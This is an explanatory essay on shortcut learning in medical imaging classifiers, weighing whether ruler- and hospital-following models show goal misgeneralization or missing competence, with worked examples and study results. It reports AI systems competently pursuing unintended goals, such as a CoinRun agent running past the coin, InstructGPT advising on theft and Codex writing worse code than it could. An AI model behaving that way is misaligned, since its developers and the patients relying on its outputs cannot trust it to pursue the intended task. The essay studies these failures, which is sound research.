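# Wrong goal or missing competence? Shortcut learning in clinical imaging AI

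## What is a clinical shortcut, and why might it be called a wrong goal?

In the 2010s, an algorithm for classifying photographs of skin lesions was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) explains that rulers and cancer tended to appear together in the images, so the algorithm had come to use rulers as a sign of cancer.

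A ruler that works this way is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but becomes uninformative or misleading where the model is used. Kelly and colleagues also reported other shortcuts, including surgical ink on the skin, the model of scanner used for a hip X-ray, and the portable machines that hospitals used for some chest X-rays. In each case, the developers had an *intended task*, such as finding cancer or pneumonia, but the model scored well partly by relying on the shortcut.

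AI safety researchers have classed some of these cases as *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that on new data the model is capable of the intended task but competently does a different one, even though its training labels were correct. The alternative is a *capability failure*, in which the model cannot do the intended task on new data, even after light retuning. Both descriptions fit a classifier that calls a harmless mole cancerous because there is a ruler in the photo.

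### Training and scoring a classifier

An image classifier takes in a picture and gives a score for each possible label. Its developers start with pictures that are already labelled. For skin lesions, the label is a diagnosis from an expert dermatologist or from laboratory examination of the tissue, according to *artificial intelligence*, a page on the dermatology reference site DermNet. Layers of filters turn each picture into maps of its features, and a final stage sorts those maps into classes.

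A neural network learns its filters through training. Its many adjustable numbers begin at random values. The network makes a prediction, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an optimiser changes the numbers slightly to reduce that error. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) described this cycle and its weakness in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The cycle strengthens whatever brings the output closer to the label, whether or not it is a sign of cancer, so the network can learn to rely on a ruler as readily as on an irregular border.

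Developers usually set aside a random part of the same collection and test the model on it. The common measure is the *AUC*, the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how the model arrived at them.

A model can perform well above chance using only a shortcut. Suppose rulers appear beside 60% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones, and a model gives high scores to pictures with a ruler and low scores to the rest. A random malignant picture scores higher than a random benign one when only the malignant one has a ruler, which happens in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of pairs. In another 42%, both pictures have a ruler or neither does, and these ties count as half, adding 21 points. The model's AUC is therefore 0.75, although it uses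 no information about skin. In a clinic where doctors put a ruler beside 10% of lesions of either kind, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

That move is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. Such shifts are common in hospitals. Kelly and colleagues listed changing patient populations and clinical practice as causes, and added that a new algorithm may alter practice and so change the data it receives. A random split of one collection cannot reveal the problem, because the held-back pictures have the same rulers in the same places. The remedy is to test on data from other institutions, but in a review Kelly and colleagues cited, only 6% of 516 published studies of diagnostic imaging AI had done so.

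Even when a model's AUC is sound, a clinic has to choose an operating point, the score above which the model's output counts as a positive finding, and a point chosen at one hospital may not work at another. In one study of abnormal chest X-rays that Kelly and colleagues cited, the share of normal cases that the model correctly cleared ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets at the same operating point. A drop in performance after a change of hospital might therefore come from a shortcut, or from a threshold that no longer suits the patients.

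### Why training favours the easy rule

In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance because it had been sorting the pictures by position.

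At least three rules would have solved the original problem: sorting by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three give the right answers on the training pictures and on any test set with the same arrangement, so nothing in the data identified shape as the intended rule, and a person looking at the pictures has to supply that information.

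Geirhos and colleagues argued that a network learns whichever rule is easiest for it to learn, and that ease depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser. Without those factors the claim would be close to circular, because the usual evidence that a rule was easy is that the network learned it. The most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, and the usual optimisers tend to favour simple functions. A convolutional network, the type common in image analysis, could not have learned the location shortcut in the stars and moons example, because its design prevents it. More data of the same kind does little to prevent shortcuts, since a larger collection usually contains the same regularities.

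Chance also plays a part. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but differ elsewhere. In one case, they trained a model ten times to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye, changing only the random starting values in the last phase of training. They then compared the ten versions on an ordinary test set of 3,712 images and on 287 images from a type of camera not used in training.

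The models' AUCs varied more on the unfamiliar camera, and the smaller sample does not easily explain the increase (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models were calibrated almost identically on each of the four familiar camera types but very differently on the fifth. The ordinary test had therefore rated some models as equivalent even though they processed images differently. The experiment did not identify the features behind the difference, and ten models and one new camera are a small sample. A parallel experiment with skin photographs gave weaker results, with models differing by more than chance would readily explain on only one of the four skin types examined.

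D'Amour and colleagues distinguished underspecification from a second cause, which they called structural. Surgical ink is their example. A doctor who marks a lesion as suspicious may know things that the photograph doesn't show, in which case the ink adds information about the label. A model then has to use the ink to get the best possible score on the training distribution. Every retraining should therefore produce the same defect, whereas underspecification produces models that disagree with one another. Rulers are probably at least partly a structural cause too, if doctors are more likely to measure a lesion that already worries them.

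Both accounts explain why a model might use a shortcut, but not whether it could also have recognised the disease. Geirhos and colleagues left room for both answers. They described shortcut learning in general as a "failure to generalise in the intended direction", which sounds like a misdirected ability. But they wrote that a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify hospitals had managed its predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all", which suggests the ability was missing.

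### A skilful run to the wrong place

The clearest example of a wrong goal comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 different computer-generated levels, so it could not rely on memorising a route, but the coin was always at the far right, against a wall.

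After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped the obstacles and avoided the enemies, and it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its skill at getting through levels but did not use it to collect coins.

Langosco and colleagues separately counted the runs in which the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. These runs are failures of capability in this game, and an observer could easily tell them apart from runs in which the agent moved competently to the wrong place.

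They also tested their description of the agent's behaviour. "Go to the wall" would have explained the first results as well as "go right", so they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Their wording was still cautious. They held that showing a plausible alternative objective was enough, and the word *goal* here summarises a pattern of behaviour.

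When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer, and more random placement reduced it further. They trained a series of agents on different mixtures of levels rather than correcting the misdirected agent, so the experiment doesn't quite show that the original agent lacked only a hint about which thing mattered. A small change to the training levels was not always enough. In a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, and agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

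In the skin classifier, the lesion corresponds to the coin and the ruler to the right-hand end of the level. In both cases, the two appeared together in training but not always afterwards.

But the parallel is incomplete. Jumping over obstacles helps an agent reach either the coin or the wall, so the agent shows its competence even in a run that fails. A classifier only outputs a number, and if that number depends on the ruler, an observer learns that the network can detect rulers but not whether it can recognise a melanoma. Langosco and colleagues argued that in reinforcement learning, capability corresponds roughly to an understanding of how the environment works and the goal to the reward, which gives a way to separate them. They considered this separation difficult in *supervised learning*, the training on labelled examples that produces image classifiers.

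Other safety researchers have defined goal misgeneralization more broadly. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) holds that it can occur in any learning system. In one example, the researchers gave a language model called Gopher ten worked evaluations of expressions such as x + y − 3, each of which included questions about two unknown values before the answer. When later expressions had no unknowns, Gopher still produced a question before answering, such as "What's 6?". It could handle expressions with one or three unknowns, so it could evidently do the arithmetic. A ruler-following classifier does not by itself provide that kind of evidence of competence.

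### Two kinds of robustness, two kinds of repair

The distinction predates the CoinRun experiment. Langosco and colleagues traced it to two 2019 texts, a report on learned optimisation by Evan Hubinger and others and a short companion note, *2-D Robustness*, by Mikulik (2019), who also co-wrote the report. Engineers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working in new conditions. Mikulik proposed two axes, which he labelled roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". A system low on the first axis breaks down when conditions change, while one high on the first but low on the second still competently pursues something its designers did not want.

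On this picture, more robustness is not always an improvement. Mikulik thought that one might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. He was writing only about systems that have learned to run their own search for good actions, and he admitted that there was as yet no obvious way to measure either axis. A reader of the note suggested measuring competence by inferring from the system's behaviour what it seems to be pursuing, training a new system to do equally well at that, and counting the training steps it needs. A higher count would mean that the first system had kept more of its competence.

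Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explained why the distinction matters in practice. They considered a system that plans its actions using two learned parts. One predicts what state of the world will follow from an action, and the other estimates how much reward that state will bring. If the system fails because its predictions are poor, better predictions will probably help. But if its reward estimates are systematically off, better predictions may not help and can make matters worse, because the system then plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

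An image classifier does no planning and has no such separate parts, so the argument applies only by analogy. But developers of clinical models do face a similar choice. If a network has never learned to recognise melanoma, it needs better images of melanoma or a design that can pick up finer detail. If it has learned to recognise melanoma but still relies on the ruler, a larger network trained on more pictures from the same clinics could just become better at spotting rulers, even partly visible ones. It would need pictures in which rulers appear no more often with cancer than without it. If CoinRun is any guide, it may not need many.

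When a clinical model follows the ruler, the ink or the portable scanner, the right repair depends on whether it could have found the disease or had never learned how. Its failures alone do not show which is the case.

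## How can a wrong goal be told apart from missing competence in an image classifier?

A classifier doesn't visibly show skill the way the CoinRun agent does when it runs to the wall, so a definition that covers classifiers needs another measure of competence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the full paper behind the Gopher example, uses how quickly someone can retrain the model.

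### Capable of a task, consistent with a goal

Shah and colleagues call a model *capable* of a task in a given setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording the prompt for a language model, but for an image classifier it means further training on a small number of images.

Their other term involves no tuning. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in a setting if the model, left as it is, already performs some task well there. Its goals, in this sense, are the capabilities it exhibits without help. It can have several at once, and Shah and colleagues do not require it to represent a goal internally or to want anything. (Whether "goal" is then a good word is a separate dispute.)

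Goal misgeneralization combines the two. In the new setting, the model still has the capabilities that the intended task needs, but its behaviour is consistent with some other task instead. Applying the term to the skin classifier, in a clinic where rulers are unrelated to cancer, means claiming that it finds cancer badly, that it finds rulers well, and that a little retraining would make it find cancer well. The classifier's outputs can establish the first two claims, but the third is about how it would perform after retraining that nobody has done yet.

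A network's competence can depend on the setting. It might read lesions well in images from the cameras it was trained on but lose that ability with a new camera. A test that retrains it on images from the old cameras would then overstate its competence in the new clinic, so the retraining images have to come from the clinic where the model failed.

Shah and colleagues also set three requirements for the examples in their paper. The model should do well in training and then badly in the new setting, without further training. It should visibly keep clear capabilities in the new setting. It should also score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task there, so that an observer can attribute a goal to it.

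In one of their examples, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot often showed it the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent followed it around the obstacles, incurring penalties that it could observe. In a separate test, they flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. Following the wrong bot meets all three requirements, while getting stuck is only bad behaviour.

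### Latent or absent

The idea that tuning can bring out a hidden capability comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. In that paper, evidence for a *latent* capability can come from rewording the prompt, fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, or even directly modifying the network, provided that the technique draws only on what is already in the model. Shah and colleagues replaced that condition with a comparison to learning from scratch, which is easier to measure.

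The Codex researchers found that the model wrote worse code when a task followed subtly faulty programs than when it followed correct ones. They inferred that it could have written better code. The faulty programs might instead have disrupted the model's performance, leaving it unable to write good code in that setting, but the researchers thought this unlikely because its training data contained plenty of bad code.

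This reasoning is harder to apply to a classifier. Under the Codex paper's criteria, a model counts as misaligned only if it can produce the output the user wanted and can distinguish situations that call for that output from situations that call for another. Any classifier meets the first condition, since it can output "benign". The test therefore depends on whether the classifier can tell benign images from malignant ones, which is the ability in doubt.

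Researchers still distinguish latent capabilities from absent ones, but they do not all draw the boundary in the same place. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (altering a network's internal activity as it runs) can elicit it, and as absent if the model would need explicit training. By that definition, a classifier that needs even brief retraining lacks the ability. Shah and colleagues' boundary suits classifiers better, since most of them take no prompts, but it leaves open how much retraining counts as light. They called their definition provisional and hoped someone would find a better one.

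### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization without retraining, using the whole path a system takes. They built on a distinction that Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg drew in *Agents and Devices* (2018) between two ways of explaining behaviour. A *device* explanation is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An *agent* explanation is a reward plus the assumption that the system acts to obtain it.

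Let τ stand for a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. Each kind of explanation gives τ a probability:

p_agent(τ) = the sum, over possible rewards R, of p(τ given R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = the sum, over possible rules d, of p(τ given d) × prior(d)

The priors are the weights the observer gives to each reward or rule before seeing any behaviour. Under this definition, a system undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average over its trajectories there.

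Langosco and colleagues computed both quantities in a small grid maze. One policy (a way of choosing actions) reliably went to the square where the goal had been during training, and its calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999. Another policy had memorised a single route and behaved randomly once the researchers moved the starting point, and its probability was 0.07. The formula distinguished a wrong goal from a loss of competence, as they had hoped.

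Comparing agent and device explanations is much less useful for a system that makes one prediction per image. The device explanation "if there is a ruler, output malignant" and the agent explanation "this system gets a reward for outputting malignant when there is a ruler" predict the same answer for every photograph. Orseau and colleagues showed that an observer's initial bias can fade as the trajectory grows longer, but if the two explanations agree on a thousand photographs, those photographs give no reason to prefer either one, and the conclusion still depends on the priors. The agent explanation is more useful in a maze, because a single target square accounts for dozens of moves from different places, while a device explanation needs a reaction for each situation. Orseau and colleagues discuss a thermostat as the borderline case, since "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the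 temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, and a ruler rule is at least as borderline.

A classifier is hard to describe in terms of goals mainly because its answer about one mole has no effect on the next mole, rather than because it doesn't plan. Orseau and colleagues point out that one of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo plays well by reacting to each position, without searching ahead, and that "it wants to win" is still a far shorter description than a list of its weights. Unlike a classifier's answers, though, that network's moves lead to further positions in the same game.

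The definition also contains no condition about the intended task, and more data could not make up for that. Even if someone showed that a ruler-following network counts as an agent, they would still not know whether it could recognise a melanoma. Shah and colleagues deliberately added the condition that a model must be capable of the intended task, and said that they would call a model without that ability a failure of capability generalization.

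Langosco and colleagues did not offer their formula for classifiers, and they had doubts about separating the two failures in supervised learning. They illustrated these doubts with adversarial examples, which are images with changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make a network give a wrong answer. One can see such an answer as a malfunction, or as the competent use of a pattern that predicted the label in training but that no person would have chosen. Even for agents, they thought the formula had limited practical use, because a sensible prior over rewards is generally hard to choose and the computation becomes intractable in large environments.

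### The ruler and hospital cases

The definition with the retraining test is therefore more useful for clinical classifiers, and Shah and colleagues applied it to them. In an appendix, they wrote that spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization" and listed four cases from earlier literature.

| Intended task | Task the model performed instead | Capability listed |
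|---|---|---|
| Detect tumours in skin photographs | Detect rulers | Image feature detection |
| Detect pneumonia in chest X-rays | Detect the hospital | Image feature detection |
| Detect criminals from photographs of faces | Detect smiles | Image feature detection |
| Detect wolves among huskies | Detect snow | Image feature detection |

The text around the table is tentative, saying that one *can interpret* the ruler and hospital results this way. Even so, the last column is a weak point because the capability it lists, "image feature detection", is so general that any working classifier has it. The capabilities listed elsewhere in the paper are specific and observable, such as dodging monsters, performing arithmetic or getting around an obstacle course. A network that can find a ruler has detected an image feature, so the evidence for the capability is the same as the evidence for the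 wrong goal, and nothing independent supports the claim that the network could have found the tumour.

The problem is clearest in research that tried to predict from a photograph whether a person was a criminal, which Shah and colleagues do not endorse. If faces carry no information about criminality, no amount of tuning could bring out an ability to detect it. Yet the table lists the same capability for that model as for the others. Since this capability can be listed even when the task may be impossible, it cannot show that a model retained competence at a possible task.

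The appendix reports no retraining that would test whether these classifiers could learn tumours or pneumonia from few extra pictures. If they could, one might defend the entry by saying that detecting good general-purpose features brings the intended ability with it. This may well be true of some networks, but it has to be tested for each one.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) hold, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They stress that any such claim depends on the choice of test cases and on what counts as success. For example, they imagine testing whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If the test uses only Yuan dynasty vases, his success is evidence about his ability with Ming vases only so far as the two kinds are alike. Similarly, a classifier's success at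 detecting rulers is weak evidence that it can detect melanomas, because the two are not much alike.

### What to ask of a shortcut

Classifying a failure by Shah and colleagues' definition requires separate evidence on whether the labels were right, whether the outputs solve an alternative task well, and whether the model has retained its competence at the intended task.

The labels are the first thing to check, because faulty labels change the diagnosis of the failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two failures by what is wrong with the specification, meaning whatever the developers used to tell the system what they wanted. It attributes goal misgeneralization to an underspecified specification, where several goals fit the training data, and specification gaming to an incorrect one. A classifier that perfectly fits wrong labels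 will do the wrong thing, which is a *specification failure*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly separates a faulty target from faulty generalisation, but it describes the latter as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data, with no condition about competence, so almost any shortcut would qualify.

It is not always possible to tell whether a model has learned a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store although its developers had trained it to be harmless. This looks like a wrong goal, but the people who rated its answers during training had been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred the advice. One of the developers guessed that the ratings of such answers had been quite noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided. A laboratory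 diagnosis of a mole is usually easier to check than a rater's preference, though clinical labels also have problems.

An *alternative task* has to be specific, and the model has to perform it nearly as well as possible on images where it and the intended task require different answers. If any task were allowed, every model would meet this condition, because one could define the task as "give the answers that this model gives" and the model would score perfectly. Detecting a ruler and identifying the hospital are good candidates because a person can record whether an image contains a ruler, or which hospital it came from, independently of the model.

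The remaining criterion is *retained competence*, which is how well the model can do the intended task after light retuning, compared with learning it from scratch on the same data. If the labels were right and the model detects rulers very well but has no retained competence, the failure is one of capability, even if its behaviour looks goal-directed.

Geirhos and colleagues offer a rule for cases in which nobody has checked what a system has learned. They describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from such cases that researchers should never attribute to high-level abilities what shortcut learning can adequately explain.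 Applied to a ruler-following classifier, this rule makes missing competence the default assumption and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the network learned about lesions, though it may still turn out to have done so.

### A thousand photographs

Suppose a training set has 1,000 correctly labelled photographs of skin lesions. Of the 100 malignant lesions, 90 have a ruler beside them, and of the 900 benign ones, 45 do. The rule "ruler means cancer" correctly classifies 90 malignant and 855 benign lesions, giving an accuracy of 94.5%. A model that ignores rulers and correctly classifies 90% of the lesions of each kind has an accuracy of 90%. Training that selects only for accuracy will therefore favor the ruler rule.

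Raw accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that always answered "benign" would also get 90%. But the ruler rule still scores higher when both classes count equally. It correctly classifies 90% of malignant and 95% of benign lesions, an average of 92.5%.

In the training data, the 10 malignant lesions without a ruler and the 45 benign lesions with one were evidence against the ruler rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call such cases *distinguishing*, because following the proxy goal in them can mean doing badly at the true one. They proved that if distinguishing cases are rare enough in training, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere can score close enough to the best possible for ordinary training to accept it. Their setting is reinforcement learning, but a classifier can be treated as playing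 a one-move game. Here 55 of the 1,000 pictures are distinguishing, so if training can end at any score within 5.5 percentage points of perfect, it may produce a classifier that follows only the ruler rule.

Suppose we now test the models on 400 new photographs, 100 for each combination of diagnosis and ruler. Half of the photographs are distinguishing, because the presence of a ruler doesn't match the diagnosis. The ruler rule is right about cancer 50% of the time, which is chance, but it still detects rulers perfectly. The lesion reader remains 90% accurate at identifying cancer and would be 50% accurate at identifying rulers. The outputs therefore show which model is good at the alternative task of detecting rulers.

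A real network might combine the two signs, outputting "malignant" only if there is a ruler and the lesion also looks malignant. If its mistakes about lesions are unrelated to rulers, it correctly classifies 81 of the 100 malignant lesions in training and, on average, 895.5 of the 900 benign ones. Its training accuracy is therefore nearly 97.7%, higher than with either sign alone. On the balanced pictures, its accuracy drops to 70% for detecting cancer and is only 75% for detecting rulers. It has clearly learned something about lesions, but neither cancer detection nor ruler detection describes its behavior well.

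Shah and colleagues found a similar mixture in a grid game where an agent had to collect apples, and also shields while monsters were present. An agent trained on short games, where monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, though less consistently than an agent that sought only shields would have. They placed its goal on a spectrum between the intended goal and the fully wrong one. Many clinical models probably fall in between too, since training rewards them for using both the disease and the shortcut.

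With a mixture of this kind, the outputs can reveal competence without retraining. Among pictures with a ruler, the network that needs both signs labels 90% of the malignant lesions "malignant" but only 10% of the benign ones. The ruler cannot explain that difference, although another shortcut might. Competence is harder to detect in a network that follows only the ruler.

### What retuning would reveal

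Imagine two networks that both label a lesion malignant exactly when the picture contains a ruler. Network A also computes features of the lesion that would support 90% accuracy, but its final layer gives them no weight. Network B has not learned such features. Both networks give the same answer for each of the 1,400 pictures, so comparing their answers cannot distinguish them.

A researcher could now take 200 more photographs, 50 for each combination of diagnosis and ruler, and use them for *last-layer retraining*, which freezes the features a network has learned and refits only its final layer. Because the ruler does not predict the diagnosis in these photographs, relying on it no longer helps the refitted layer classify them. In network A, the layer can use the lesion features instead, and accuracy on the 400 test pictures should rise towards 90%. Network B has no other useful features,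 so its accuracy should stay near 50%.

| Model | Cancer, original pictures | Cancer, balanced pictures | Rulers, balanced pictures | Cancer, balanced pictures, after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows the ruler, has lesion features | 94.5% | 50% | 100% | near 90% |
| B: follows the ruler, lacks lesion features | 94.5% | 50% | 100% | near 50% |
| Reads the lesion only | 90% | 90% | 50% | near 90% |
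| Needs both signs | 97.7% | 70% | 75% | near 90% |

Shah and colleagues describe a toy program that shows why refitting works for one network and not the other. It books flights by weighting three features: cost, number of stops, and whether any flight is at night. They count resetting those weights as quick tuning. A user can make the program choose the most expensive flight by putting all the weight on cost. But no setting makes it choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that. The final layer of a typical classifier also takes a weighted sum of features, and network B, like the flight program, lacks a feature it would need.

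The definition also requires a comparison with learning from scratch. Suppose a fresh network, starting from random values and trained on the same 200 photographs, reaches 60% on the test pictures. Network A's lead of about 30 percentage points is its retained competence, so the diagnosis is goal misgeneralization. Network B shows no retained competence, which makes it a capability failure. With 400 test pictures, chance alone can easily move a score by two or three points, so a lead of that size would be weak evidence of retained competence.

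The comparison needs more care because many medical classifiers start from a network already trained on everyday photographs, rather than from random values. Such a network may learn to read lesions fairly well from 200 pictures even if its medical training taught it only about rulers. A fairer comparison is with a copy of the same starting network that never had the medical training. If the copy does just as well after retuning, the ability came from general image feature detection, and the medical training added nothing to it.

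A poor result after refitting the final layer also doesn't prove that the network lacks information about the lesion. Refitting can use only information that a weighted sum can extract, and the network may hold information about the lesion in a more complex form that deeper retraining would recover. But the more layers a researcher retrains, and the more pictures they use, the more likely they are to teach the network something new, which makes the Codex proviso against adding capabilities hard to enforce.

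Balancing the rulers does not balance other cues. If doctors had drawn in ink around most of the malignant lesions among the 200, the refitted layer might rely on the ink instead of the ruler. It would then do well on test pictures marked the same way, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had been able to tell malignant lesions from benign ones all along.

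## Did X-ray models learn where an image came from instead of the disease?

Chest X-rays from two hospitals can differ in ways unrelated to the lungs, such as the make of the scanner, the image-processing software, and the metal letter a technician puts in the corner to mark left or right. If one hospital also has many more cases of pneumonia, these differences predict the label, and a network trained on images from both hospitals can use them as a shortcut. Shah and colleagues' table lists this kind of case as "detect the hospital".

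### Pneumonia at three hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested how well pneumonia detectors work at hospitals that didn't supply their training images. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions, where the share labelled as pneumonia differed greatly.

| Source | X-rays | Patients | Labelled pneumonia |
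|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed. The program that processed Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

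The researchers took a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained separate versions of it further on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both. They set aside a fifth of the patients at those two hospitals for testing and used the Indiana images only as an outside test of pneumonia detection. These are the AUCs.

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
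|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an advantage only when the test mixed images from the two. It did much better than the other models on the pooled test, with an AUC of 0.931, but on Mount Sinai images alone it did no better than the model trained only there, and on NIH images alone it did slightly worse than the NIH model.

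After outside reviewers saw the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a trivial model for comparison. It ignored the X-ray and assigned each patient their hospital's average pneumonia rate. Its AUC on the pooled test set was 0.861.

That number follows from the difference in prevalence. The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At the rates in the first table, about 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the images without it did. If we pair a random image with pneumonia and a random image without it, then in about 74% of pairs (0.92 × 0.80) the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from the NIH, so the trivial model ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half, which brings the total to about 0.86. If the two hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia,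 Mount Sinai would supply the same share of images with and without it, and ranking by hospital would give an AUC of 0.5.

### How easy the hospital was to recognise

A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images.

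Heatmaps of the regions that influenced this network pointed strongly to the corners, where the metal letters were. The letters looked different at different hospitals, which made the task trivial. But the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the letters would not have hidden where an image came from. They suggested that the network could be using subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images.

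Restricting a model to one hospital does not necessarily remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency scans were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

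### Changing only the prevalence

Being able to recognise the hospital does not prove that a pneumonia model uses that information. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues trained a model on each of five collections of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every collection 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

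The second column below applies the arithmetic for the trivial model to these rates. The other AUCs are the researchers' measurements.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Model, pooled test | Model, Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
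| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The models did better on the pooled test as the difference between the hospitals grew in either direction. This is strong evidence that they were using which hospital an image came from, because nothing else about the collections was meant to change. The balanced model did about equally well on the pooled test and in Indiana, while the other four did significantly worse in Indiana.

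It is less clear whether the unbalanced models also learned less about pneumonia. They scored lower than the balanced model on the Indiana data, as one would expect if the shortcut had displaced some of that learning. But Indiana had only 39 images labelled as pneumonia, so the scores are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced model and 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest-scoring model.

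### Did the pneumonia model detect the hospital?

The pooled model's outputs separated the hospitals well. A hypothetical model that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, but had the pooled model's AUCs within each hospital (0.805 and 0.733), would score about 0.93 on the pooled test, as the real model did. The models trained at a single hospital, which could not learn that disease rates differed between the hospitals, scored only 0.773 and 0.862 on the same test.

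But the model did more than detect the hospital. It had an AUC of 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone, where knowing the hospital is no help. Some of that may come from shortcuts within the hospital. Portable scans with a recorded department made up 73% of Mount Sinai's images, and by the study's figures about 40% of them had a pneumonia label, against about 17% of the rest. A model that used only this difference would have an AUC of about 0.60, so the portable scanner alone cannot explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues' verdict on such detectors seems too harsh for this one, though nobody checked whether it relied on signs of pneumonia or other signs of serious illness.

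Training had also rewarded the model for learning more than which hospital an image came from. A third of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, so a model that relied only on the hospital would have made many errors there. The resulting model resembles the imaginary skin classifier that used both the ruler and the lesion's appearance.

The model's score fell from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana, but the Indiana score is about as good as its score within Mount Sinai and better than its score within the NIH. The score seems to have fallen because the model could no longer gain from telling two hospitals apart, and there is little sign that it got worse at recognising pneumonia. It was only moderately good at that to begin with, so the scores within each hospital are weak evidence for goal misgeneralization.

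### The same traces in 2025

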